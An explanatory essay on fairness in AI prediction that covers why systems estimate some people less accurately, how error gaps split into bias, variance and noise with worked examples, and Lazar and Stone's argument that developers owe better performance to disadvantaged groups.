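# Does fairness require an AI to learn more about the people it knows least?

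## What it means for an AI to know some people less well than others

Many AI systems make estimates about people. Speech-recognition software estimates which words a speaker said, a credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and a chat assistant guesses what its user wants from a request that leaves out most of the details. These estimates draw on examples of other people that the developer used to build the system, and on facts the system has about the particular person. For some people the examples, the facts, or both are limited, so the estimates about them are worse.

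In the loose sense used here, an AI system knows a person poorly if it estimates their outcomes, needs or preferences less accurately than it estimates other people's. This can be true even when the system has a lot of data about the person. A shop may have ten years of a customer's purchase records, for example, and still be unable to predict what she wants for dinner.

The usual measure of the problem is the error gap (some papers call it the discrimination level), which is the difference between two groups in a system's average error. In speech recognition, the standard measure of error is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports this rate for Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM systems on recordings of speakers from the Pacific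 Northwest of the United States. The average across the four systems was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The widest error gap, between Caucasian American and ChicanX speakers, was 8 percentage points.

An error gap doesn't measure how good the service is, though. Amazon's system had a 13% error rate on ChicanX speakers, lower than any of the other three companies' rates on Caucasian Americans. A ChicanX speaker would do better with Amazon's system, despite its gap, than with a rival that served everyone equally badly.

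### Three ways of being poorly known

A speech recogniser has the voice of someone with an unusual accent to work with, but it lacks examples of other people who sound like her. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 points (Irish English against standard southern British) to 26 points (Vietnamese English against mainstream American, for people reading aloud from *The Little Prince*). Scarcity of examples is a likely cause, though not necessarily the only one. In VoxPopuli, a common speech collection, English in 15 European accents makes up 29 of roughly 1,800 transcribed hours. Metzger and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers'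 technical reports took any account of accent, so a developer may not know which speakers its system knows poorly.

A loan applicant with a thin credit file has a different problem. The training data may include millions of people like her, but the lender has too few features to tell which of them she is like. A feature is one recorded fact about a person that the system uses, such as income or a stated preference. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that about 7.0 million American adults (2.7%) had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record too old or too scanty for a standard model to score. They also cut the bureau's widely cited figure for adults without a record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. Most of the difference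 was people who had a record that didn't yield a score. Thin files also affect accuracy. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, trace the poorer performance of credit scores for minority and low-income applicants mainly to the contents of their files.

Other people have wishes that differ from what the system assumes by default. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the example of a user who asks a chat assistant to plan a trip to a city. Visitors tend to fall into a few patterns, such as museums and historic sites or restaurants and cafés, and the request seldom shows which one the user prefers. The assistant fills in the rest from what most people like. This suits most people, but a traveller who wants to spend three days looking at tram depots is sent to the cathedral instead.

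Defaults of this kind can come directly from training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 60% of the people rating a model's answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the average produces a model that is direct with everybody. As the number of preferences grows, fewer users get everything they want. If users split 60/40 on formality, on detail and on style, and the three preferences are independent, only about 22% of users get what they want on all three, and about 6% get it on none.

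How much real assistants favour popular options depends on the task. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users, each of whom followed both pages in the pair. With no information about the user, the model slightly favoured the more popular page (an effect of 0.21 standard deviations). The effect fell to 0.08 when the prompt included the user's age, gender, ten liked pages and a summary of their posts. In a second study, 348 participants picked films, books or podcasts from a catalogue. When the model had no information about the participants, its picks were much more mainstream than theirs, by about 2.2 standard deviations.

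These problems require different kinds of learning. The recogniser can get better at understanding the applicant's accent from recordings of other speakers, without any new information from her. Her thin file requires more facts about her. Unusual wishes require elicitation, which means asking people directly about their needs or preferences. This is difficult because people often haven't formed a preference about options they have never heard of. In the shopping conversations in *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences, even after using every available turn. One person can be poorly known in all of these ways at once.

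### Serving people and judging them

Travellers use a trip planner for themselves, while lenders use a credit model to assess applicants. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for checking models, gives standard names for what can go wrong in each case. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for one person than for another. Allocation harms occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring, school admissions and lending.

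When a system serves a person's own ends, she bears the loss from its errors. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides such losses into alienation, extra labour (the time someone spends getting a product to work as well for her as it does for others) and loss of the service itself. Knowing more about the person nearly always helps in these cases.

The "nearly" is needed because an assistant can store more facts about a user without making more accurate estimates. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models user profiles and memories of earlier chats. The models brought personal details into unrelated questions, offered fewer useful options, and agreed with users too readily. Average scores on these three problems worsened by 46%, 42% and 62% respectively. *Remembered as Brief* (2026)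 found something similar in 20 scenarios where a user faced a choice. With a neutral memory, at most 3% of answers rested on an unstated assumption about the user. With several kinds of memory describing the user, the figure for the DeepSeek model rose to between 34% and 58%. These look like failures to use information well, and a better-designed assistant might avoid them. But by the definition above, an assistant that guesses more when given a longer profile does not know its user any better.

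Judging is different in principle, and some arithmetic shows why. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out a model by the economist Edmund Phelps from 1972. An employer wants to know how productive a worker is but sees only an imperfect signal, such as a test score. If both productivity and the error in the signal follow bell curves, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

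estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of productivity within the worker's group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. When the signal is precise, w is near 1 and the estimate is close to the individual's signal; when it is noisy, w is near 0 and the estimate is close to the group average. In a yes-or-no case such as loan default, the equivalent of the group average is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the group (here, the share of its borrowers who default).

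Say the group average is 60, and w is 0.8 for people the employer knows well and 0.4 for people it knows poorly. A worker with a signal of 80 gets an estimate of 76 if well known and 68 if poorly known. With a pass mark of 70, ignorance costs her the job. A worker with a signal of 40 gets 44 if well known and 52 if poorly known. With a pass mark of 50, ignorance gets him the job. He has no reason to welcome further inquiry, and better tests for everybody in his position would leave him worse off. (Whether he has a fair claim to that kind of luck is another matter.)

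If pay equals the estimate, these effects cancel across the whole group because, as Onuchic notes, the average estimate equals the group average however noisy the signal is. They don't cancel if people have to clear a pass mark. Noise pulls estimates towards the group's average, so fewer members of a poorly known group clear a mark set above that average, and more clear one set below it. When a good is very scarce, the mark will usually be high, so the poorly known group loses places overall. Better information would win some back, though not every member would gain, and if the number of places is fixed, each place they gain is one somebody else loses.

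### Knowing the group and knowing the person

The same formula shows that a system can learn about someone by getting a better estimate of the group she belongs to or a better signal about her in particular. A better group estimate helps a lot with accents, because people with the same accent share much of what the software needs to learn, but it often helps very little with values and habits.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models matched a person's survey answers better when given a short demographic profile (age, education, occupation and so on). It used 55 questions and 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The profile brought five of the models' answers closer to the respondent's own. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But this improvement came largely from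 the answers moving towards those of a typical member of the respondent's demographic group. For 81% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's centre than the respondent's own answers were. When the researchers made the same comparison using another real member of the group in place of GPT-5.1, the figure was about 50%.

That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because when a system has only a demographic label, the group's centre is its best guess, as in Phelps's formula. An ideal statistician would score even higher on this measure. The result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, is more worrying, because the profile made its answers less accurate and it still pulled 69% of respondents towards their group.

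In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), a record of a person's past movements helped a language model predict where they would go next. Adding correct demographic attributes raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while shuffling those attributes among people lowered it by 4.8 points. This suggests the model used the attributes even though correct ones didn't measurably help. An organisation that tries to learn more about poorly known people by collecting their age, ethnicity and postcode may end up knowing them hardly any better.

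### Who could owe the learning

A duty needs someone to hold it, and there are three candidates.

Only the model is present when the user makes a request, so it is the natural one to ask a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that users can't foresee every detail an assistant will need, and its results suggest that assistants can learn, through interaction, to ask for what is missing. A duty on the model can mean a requirement on how people build it, so nobody has to decide whether software can have obligations. But a model can't record more Vietnamese speakers of English in the middle of a conversation.

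The developer can do that, since it chooses the training data and the tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, but that they often don't know the settings in which others will use their models. They may also lack the motive. The study scored the detail of published evaluations from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including unequal performance across groups. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

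Unlike the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, such as a bank or a hospital, knows who its applicants or patients are and what is at stake in each decision, and it can ask for one more document. But it usually can't retrain the model. Very roughly, then, the developer should deal with the accent, the deployer with the thin file and the model with the unusual trip, although a deployer can also decide how many questions its assistant may ask.

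### Three answers

One answer is that fairness requires those responsible for an AI system to learn more about the people it knows least. On this view, people who are treated worse because the system knows too little about them have a fairness complaint, and those responsible should close the gap even when that requires some sacrifice.

Another view is that an AI should learn more about someone only when the information would improve its decisions enough to be worth getting. On this view, a gap in error rates suggests where more information might help, but doesn't by itself justify collecting it. There is no reason to collect another fact about an applicant the AI knows poorly if it wouldn't change the decision, while another question might be worth asking of a borderline applicant the AI already knows well.

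The remaining answer is that respect and privacy rule out some methods of learning about people, no matter how much those methods would improve accuracy.

In the accent case, all three answers may well support paying some willing speakers and recording them. They differ over the loan applicant if her bank offers to make up for her thin file by reading two years of her account transactions. Someone who gives the first answer will tend to think the bank owes her at least the offer. Someone who takes the economical view will need to know how often the transactions would change the decision, and what she would lose by sharing them. On the view that starts from respect, the bank might have no business reading them, even if doing so would get her the loan.

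## Where unequal error comes from: bias, variance and noise

Whether two years of bank transactions would help the loan applicant depends on why the bank's estimate of her is poor. They may help if the bank has too few facts about her, but they might not help much if it built its model from too few people like her or chose a type of model that doesn't suit them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to divide the gap in error between groups among these causes. It builds on Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000), which splits up the error of any method for building models but doesn't compare groups.

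### The error on a single file

Suppose a lender estimates applicants' yearly incomes, and that among applicants with the same recorded facts, half earn $40,000 and half earn $60,000. Nothing in the file shows which half an applicant belongs to. The lender measures its error by squared loss, the difference between the estimate and the true income multiplied by itself, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

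The lender does best by guessing $50,000 for everyone with this file. This guess is the optimal prediction, y*, meaning the one with the smallest average loss given only the recorded facts.

But the lender doesn't know y*, so it has to learn from a training sample of past applicants, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Say it could have drawn either of two samples with equal probability, and one leads to a guess of $53,000 and the other to $57,000. The main prediction, y_m, is the value that differs least, on average, from the guesses that all the possible training samples would produce. Under squared loss, it is the mean of those guesses, $55,000.

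Write y for what an applicant actually earns, ŷ for the guess of a model built from one particular sample, and L for the loss. Domingos's definitions are then:

- noise = the average of L(y*, y) over the people with this file
- bias = L(y*, y_m)
- variance = the average of L(y_m, ŷ) over the possible training samples

In thousands of dollars, the noise is 10² = 100, the bias is 5² = 25 and the variance is 2² = 4, for a total of 129. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same total, since the lender is equally likely to be wrong by 13, 17, 7 or 3.

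The sum is exact because multiplying out the squares leaves only the three squared differences and cross terms that average zero. The cross terms average zero because incomes average y*, guesses average y_m, and the sample the lender drew doesn't affect what a new applicant earns.

Bias here means the error that arises when a method's typical model misses the best available guess, for example because the method fits a straight line to a curved relationship. It doesn't mean prejudice. Variance is the error that comes from which data happened to be in the sample. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same information about a person.

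### From files to groups

Averaging these quantities over the members of a group gives Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1. For squared loss, and for any group g:

error_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g

The error gap between groups A and B is the size of the summed differences, ignoring the sign:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

These are also averages over training samples, so the theorem describes the gap a developer should expect from its way of building models. The gap in the model it actually built may be larger or smaller.

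An invented example shows how the parts add up:

| | Group A | Group B | Part of the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Record further features |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Sample more people |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | |

The system makes twice as much error on group B, and more than half of the gap comes from variance. If the developer samples enough people from group B to bring its variance down to 0.03, the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.05. If the developer instead records enough new facts to bring group B's noise down to 0.08, the gap shrinks only to 0.08, and everyone in the group has to answer more questions.

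The noise part has a special status, which Chen and colleagues state as Proposition 1. If two groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information, or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. The proof takes two lines. A gap of zero requires that

noise_B − noise_A = (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)

The best possible model has no bias or variance for either group, so the right-hand side is zero even though the left-hand side is not.

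In the example, a perfect model would still have an error of 0.08 on group A and 0.12 on group B. A developer that wants equal error without learning any new facts about group B has to leave group A with at least 0.04 of avoidable error. Some methods do this deliberately by randomising some of the better-served group's predictions. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether people in group B have a fairness complaint about the 0.04 difference.

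### Matching the remedy to the cause

Chen and colleagues propose one remedy for each source of error: more samples for variance, a different class of model for bias, and more features for noise. In the previous section's cases, the errors for the speaker with an unusual accent come mostly from variance, since the developer has too few recordings of people who sound like her, while those for the applicant with the thin file come mostly from noise.

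The assistant's error with the traveller who likes tram depots could be noise or bias. If he has never mentioned his taste, the error is noise, and only asking him will help. If he has mentioned it and the assistant still sends him to the cathedral because it gives everyone the popular answer, the error is closer to bias, and asking him again would waste his time.

Reducing bias can increase variance, though in neural networks it doesn't always. The traditional view, which Domingos shares, is that a more flexible model has less bias but more variance, because it has more freedom to fit chance patterns in its sample. That tradeoff would be bad for small groups. However, *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) measured both quantities in neural networks and found that they can fall together as the networks get wider. So a developer using neural networks may be able to lower one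 without raising the other, but has to check.

More data can reduce bias as well. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, warn against equating bias with approximation error, which is the distance between the best model of a given type and the best possible model of any type. Bias also depends on how many examples the developer has, because the main prediction does. For example, a method that estimates someone's income from the incomes of the most similar people in the sample will be systematically off when the sample is small, because the most similar people aren't very similar. As the sample grows, they become more similar and the bias shrinks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for some methods bias vanishes as the sample grows without limit. Reducing the bias that no amount of data would remove requires a different model.

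Most systems also use one model for everybody, so the data about one group affects the estimates for another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses this for two groups and finds that data from either can improve the estimates for both. It also finds that the same mistake in the shared model can increase prediction error more for one group than the other, because the groups differ in their recorded characteristics. For example, if a model slightly misjudges how much a second job adds to income, the mistake matters most in a group where many people have second jobs.

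Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derive separate bias and variance terms for each group under a shared model fitted by ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalises large coefficients. Each group's variance depends on the noise in both groups' outcomes, so less predictable outcomes in one group make the estimates for the other less stable. They also find that the gap in error between the groups can be wider under a shared model than under two separate models, each built from one group's data, even when the groups are the same size. Some of the gaps they study don't close as the model gets larger.

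When Chen and colleagues built a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, error rose for both groups, because each model had less data to learn from. A shared model can widen the gap in error between groups and still have lower error for both.

Recording more facts about each person can also raise variance, even as it reduces noise, because the model has to learn how to use each new fact from the same number of examples. Subramonian and colleagues find that a large shared model can widen the gap in error between groups when it has more features than examples. So a lender with records of only 200 people from a small group may gain little by asking each of them 50 more questions.

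### How equal error can hide unequal knowledge

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, so these differences can cancel. Suppose group A has 0.12 noise, 0.01 bias and 0.02 variance, while group B has 0.04 noise, 0.01 bias and 0.10 variance. Both groups have an error of 0.15, so an auditor who compares the totals finds no gap.

But the groups are in very different positions. Group A's members are hard for anyone to predict from these facts alone. Group B's members are easy to predict, but the system does badly on them because the developer sampled too few. More examples could remove up to two-thirds of the error on group B. By this reference's definition neither group is poorly known, since the system estimates both equally well, yet group B could reasonably complain that the developer hasn't made an easy improvement. Making it would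 create a gap by leaving group A with the higher error, though group A's members would be no worse off than before.

Something similar happens within groups. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied how often models built from different samples of the same data agree about a particular person. One test used 101 models built from COMPAS, a set of records researchers often use to test predictions of reoffending. The average error gaps between racial groups were fairly small. But the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the people in the test, so their predictions depended on which model the developer happened to pick. The disagreement was about equally common in the two groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

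A correct answer can also hide a lack of knowledge. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) examines how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one example, the model correctly links "his" to a nurse but gives the right occupation only slightly more probability than the wrong one. In the matching example with a stereotypical pronoun, it is confident and correct. Both answers are right, so a standard fairness measure shows no disparity. This uncertainty is within a single model, unlike variance across training samples, but it poses the same problem for an auditor who only counts mistakes.

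### Yes-or-no predictions

So far the parts have simply added up. They don't when a system gives yes-or-no answers and its developer counts mistakes. The measure is then zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average is the error rate. The definitions stay the same, except that the main prediction is now the answer that most of the possible models would give. The error for people with the same file becomes:

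error = c_n × noise + bias + c_v × variance

The factor c_v is 1 where the main prediction is optimal and −1 where it isn't. The factor c_n is 2p − 1, where p is the share of training samples that lead to the optimal prediction. Chen and colleagues' theorem still holds with these factors inside each group's noise and variance terms.

The minus sign means that variance can reduce error. For example, if 70% of the borrowers who share a thin file repay, the optimal prediction is "will repay", which is wrong for 30% of them, so the noise is 0.3. If the lender uses an unsuitable type of model, and 80% of the possible training samples lead it to predict default, the main prediction is wrong, so the bias is 1. The variance is 0.2, c_v is −1 and c_n is −0.6. The error rate is −0.18 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62.

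If only 60% of the samples led to a prediction of default, the variance would be higher, at 0.4, and the error rate lower, at 0.54. If all of them did, the variance would be zero and the error rate 0.70. When the typical prediction is wrong, an unstable method does better than a consistent one, because the models that depart from that prediction are right.

A duty to collect more data may not help these borrowers if the lender keeps the unsuitable type of model. With more examples, the model may give the wrong answer more consistently, and the error rate for these borrowers could go up. The lender would need to change the model first, or at the same time.

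Equal noise can also affect the gap. Suppose the noise is 0.2 and the typical answer is optimal in both groups, but 95% of the possible models give that answer in group A and only 70% do in group B. The weighted noise is then 0.18 for group A and 0.08 for group B, and the variance is 0.05 and 0.30, which add up to error rates of 0.23 and 0.38. The variance difference of 0.25 is larger than the error gap of 0.15 because the difference in weighted noise offsets part of it. Under squared loss, equal noise would not affect the gap.

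How much variance can help depends on the number of possible answers. If there are only two, any change from a wrong answer gives the right one. Domingos shows that when there are more, a change helps only if it gives the right answer, so variance helps less. For example, a speech recogniser that chooses among thousands of words will seldom switch from a wrong word to the right one by chance.

There are other ways to define these quantities for zero-one loss. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* defines variance so that it is never negative. Domingos replies, in effect, that his variance is never negative either, and that only its contribution to error changes sign. A developer reporting that "60% of the gap is variance" should therefore state the loss and the definition it used, since a different choice could give a different percentage from the same data.

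### Noise depends on what has been recorded

Noise depends on the information available for a prediction, so it isn't necessarily pure chance, as the word suggests. Suppose the earlier lender, whose applicants earn either $40,000 or $60,000, starts asking for job titles, and these separate the two halves perfectly. The optimal prediction is now $40,000 for one half and $60,000 for the other, and the noise falls from 100 to zero, even though the applicants' incomes haven't changed.

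Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables. Much of what counts as noise for a given system is therefore ignorance about individuals, which learning more about them could reduce.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* by removing facts. They divide the sources of unequal treatment into aleatoric ones, which come from the distribution of the data, and epistemic ones, which come from choices made while building the model. To measure the first kind, they estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach with unlimited data and computing power while keeping its error rates for two groups within a chosen distance of each other. They then compare real models with this limit.

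Wang and colleagues erased facts at random from two datasets, COMPAS and Adult, a set of US census records. They erased 10% of the facts about one group (men in Adult, white defendants in COMPAS) and 10%, 50% or 70% of the facts about the other (women, Black defendants), then filled each blank with the most common value. The limit fell as they erased more. Existing methods for correcting unfairness had come close to the limit on the complete data, but with 70% of the second group's facts missing, they could no longer achieve both high accuracy and similar error rates for both groups.

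This is strong evidence that the supposedly inherent part of the error depends on record-keeping, at least for these datasets. Files with real gaps may behave differently, since those facts don't go missing at random. For example, a blank for "years at current address" in a lender's file may itself be information about the applicant.

Collecting more information about people cannot remove all noise, however. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* uses interviews to find out why children who look identical in the data have different outcomes, and reports three sources. Some relevant features existed at the time but were not recorded, others were recorded imperfectly, and some events happened after the data were collected. A girl named Bella had lower grades than her record suggested, possibly because her father had since died unexpectedly and her mother had become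 depressed. A longer questionnaire could not have captured these events because they had not happened yet.

Asking more questions, or asking them more carefully, can address the first two sources. To address the third, the system would have to either make its decision later or keep watching people after the first assessment, which is a much more intrusive way of learning about them.

In medicine, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, draw a related distinction between a model that performs worse for a group than it could and a task that is harder for that group to begin with. That difficulty depends on the inputs. If a scan shows a disease less clearly in some patients, diagnosing them is harder for a hospital that relies on the scan alone, but another test might make it easier.

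### What anyone can measure

In theory, error divides exactly into bias, variance and noise, but a developer can't measure these parts directly from its data. Variance is the easiest to estimate. The developer can use bootstrapping, which means drawing a new training sample from the existing one and putting each person back after drawing them, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. It trains a model on the new sample, repeats the process many times, and records how much the models' predictions differ.

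Cooper and colleagues use it to give each person a self-consistency score, which is the probability that two of the models agree about them. If B models split into B₀ that answer no and B₁ that answer yes, the score is:

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, the score is 1 when they all agree and just under 0.5 when they split 51 to 50. About half the people in COMPAS scored below 0.7, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 19. The score doesn't depend on the true outcome, so a method can be perfectly consistent even if it is always wrong.

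Resampling can only reuse data the developer already has, which is an especially important limit for poorly known people. If a speech collection contains five speakers with a certain accent, the bootstrap shows how much the model depends on those five, but it can't show what other speakers with that accent sound like.

Noise is much harder to estimate. To measure it directly, a developer would need many people with identical files, and once a file has dozens of entries there may be no two alike. Chen and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the data, no method of estimating noise comes with a guarantee of approaching the right answer as the sample grows. They tried three on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. A method that compares each person with their nearest neighbours put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4%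 and 7% for women. Another, based on a statistical distance between high and low earners, put it between 0.1% and 4.0% for men and between 0.1% and 2.7% for women. These ranges don't even overlap. (The remaining method gave only upper limits, of 29% and 13%.)

All three methods gave men the higher figure or the higher upper limit, so it is fairly plausible that men's incomes are harder to predict from these facts. But we can't tell from these estimates how much of the gap is noise.

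This uncertainty carries over to bias, which is the error left after subtracting noise and variance. A developer can still compare two models on the same data. Under squared loss, the noise is the same for both and cancels, so any change in the gap that variance doesn't explain must come from bias. With error rates, the noise may not cancel exactly, because its weight depends on how often each method gives the optimal answer. This follows from a theorem by Chen and colleagues, although they say that noise cancels in general.

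In practice, a developer can instead try each remedy on a small scale. If adding a few thousand examples narrows the gap, variance was probably part of the cause. Chen and colleagues do this by plotting error against sample size and extending the curve.

It is often hardest to show that a model does badly on the groups it has the least data about, because small samples give imprecise error estimates. If a test covers 100 people from a group and the model is wrong about 20 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 10,000 people and the same error rate, it is about 0.8 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that estimates for small subgroups can be extremely unstable even in large datasets, and that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024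 subgroups.

The training sample adds a second source of chance, which most audits ignore. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) observes that auditing a single model can't show whether an apparent unfairness came from the process that produced the data or from fitting a small sample. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models on the common test datasets had very different error rates for the same groups, but when they averaged over many models, most of the gaps between groups nearly vanished. The Adult dataset was one of two exceptions. On COMPAS, a simple type of model wrongly predicted reoffending for 14.7% of non-white and 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend, a smaller difference than much of the literature reports.

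Those results are a good reason to distrust a gap measured on one model, but they don't show that error gaps in general are an illusion. Most of the test datasets are small collections of tabular records, and an average gap near zero may still hide differences in noise and bias that cancel. The speech recognition gaps in the previous section also appear across systems from several companies, which makes them too consistent to be accidents of one training sample.

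Newer tools are meant to give a quicker diagnosis, but their developers sometimes use the same terms to mean different things. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches a single model's errors for groups on which the model performs unusually, without needing a list of groups in advance. The method reports whether a group differs in bias or in variance. In Debelak's example, an essay-scoring system is biased if it systematically gives non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, and has high variance if it marks some of them accurately and others arbitrarily.

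This helps find a problem, but it doesn't identify the remedy. In Debelak's method, variance means how widely one model's errors are spread, so it includes noise. He suggests that a high value means the model has learned a group's features less well than the majority's. It could equally mean that the essays, or the files, contain less information about the people in that group. In the first case the developer should collect more essays, and in the second the developer would need other information about the writers.

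### What the decomposition leaves out

All of this assumes that the training sample resembles the people the system will assess. A lender's sample usually doesn't, because the lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) treats this selective feedback as a distinct source of uncertainty that can affect groups unequally. If a lender turns away nearly everyone with little credit history, it can process such applications for years without learning whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Its bootstrap will understate this uncertainty, because it resamples only the borrowers the lender accepted.

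One way to get a larger sample is to add people whose outcomes are unknown and have an algorithm guess those outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extend the decomposition to this case in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*. They acknowledge that the guessed outcomes add noise. Another worry is that, for a poorly known group, the similar people may come mostly from other groups.

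The largest omission is that the recorded outcome may measure the wrong thing. Bias, variance and noise all describe how far predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, so none of them captures mistakes in the outcomes themselves. Chen and colleagues set this problem aside, and they say in their presentation of the work that they rely on accurate outcome labels.

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that when a health-care algorithm assigned Black and white patients the same level of risk, the Black patients were sicker. A system could do this without any error gap. Suppose a hospital uses past spending on patients' care to measure how much care they need. Patients in two groups have the same need, which would cost 10 units to meet, but group A's patients receive 10 units of care and group B's receive 7 because they find it harder to get appointments. A model that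 predicts spending perfectly has no noise, bias or variance for either group, so its error gap is zero, but it understates the need of everyone in group B by 3 units. Adding more patients from group B, or more facts about each of them, would not correct this if the hospital kept predicting spending. It would have to measure need another way, such as by examining the patients.

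## The case that fairness demands learning more

Suppose a developer finds that more recordings would remove much of its software's error on a small group of speakers. Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) gives the most developed argument that the developer owes it to those speakers to collect the recordings. Its principle is that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for systematically advantaged ones.

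### Predictive justice

This principle doesn't require equal accuracy. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 12% of words wrong for an advantaged group and 24% for a disadvantaged one, and the developer could build a second version with error rates of 12% and 17%. The first version fails because the second is possible. The second passes if nobody can improve it for the disadvantaged group without making it much worse for the advantaged one, even though a gap of 5 points remains. A version that got 24% of words wrong for both groups would also fail, despite having no gap.

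The principle doesn't mention data either, so how much learning it demands depends on what "could improve" covers. If that means only what a developer can do with the data it already has, the principle demands little. A developer could then excuse poor results for Vietnamese speakers of English by pointing out that it had recorded hardly any of them, even though it chose whom to record. On the stronger reading, "could improve" also covers improvements from new recordings or new facts about people. Collecting such data is then often the first thing to try, since it can make a model better for one group without making it worse for another.

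Lazar and Stone apply this standard to predictions separately from the decisions people make with them. They place themselves between "maximalists", who tell developers to build a just society rather than a just algorithm, and "minimalists", who tell them to focus on performance and leave social costs to policy-makers. One reason for a separate standard is that people often use a prediction to justify a decision, which is circular if they judged the prediction by the decisions it would lead to. Another is that engineers who adjust predictions to fit their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone therefore suggest testing a model at a range of reasonable cut-offs and leaving the choice of cut-off to whoever has the authority to make it.

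Supporters of this view grant that fair outcomes and procedures matter more than fair predictions. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that groups with lower average outcomes typically face more false negatives, so equal accuracy may not secure either.

Lazar and Stone give two reasons to put disadvantaged groups first. Both rest on the empirical claim that our tools for understanding the world, "from sensors to the census", work better for people who are better off, because their designers treat those people's experience as normal. If so, one reason to improve performance for everyone else is remedial, since past injustice helped to cause the shortfall. The other is forward-looking, to avoid taking part in the shared assumptions that keep the injustice going. A start-up that did nothing to cause the original injustice might dismiss the first reason, but the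 second applies to it as much as to anyone.

The empirical claim is plausible for speech recognition, given the error rates for different accents, but it doesn't hold everywhere. In the census data that Chen and colleagues studied, men's incomes seemed harder to predict than women's.

On this view, a shortfall is worse the more of it someone could have avoided. A gap is also more unjust if its cause is objectionable than if its cause is an innocent statistical one. Lazar and Stone's example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) explains the role of background injustice with a thought experiment in which two societies use the same model and have the same gap. The gap is more troubling in the society where the worse-served group suffers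 greater injustice.

Other things being equal, it is also worse for a state or a big technology company to endorse an unjust model than for an individual or a small contractor to do so, because going along with injustice matters more when one has more social power. Big companies can usually better afford the data, but that is a separate point.

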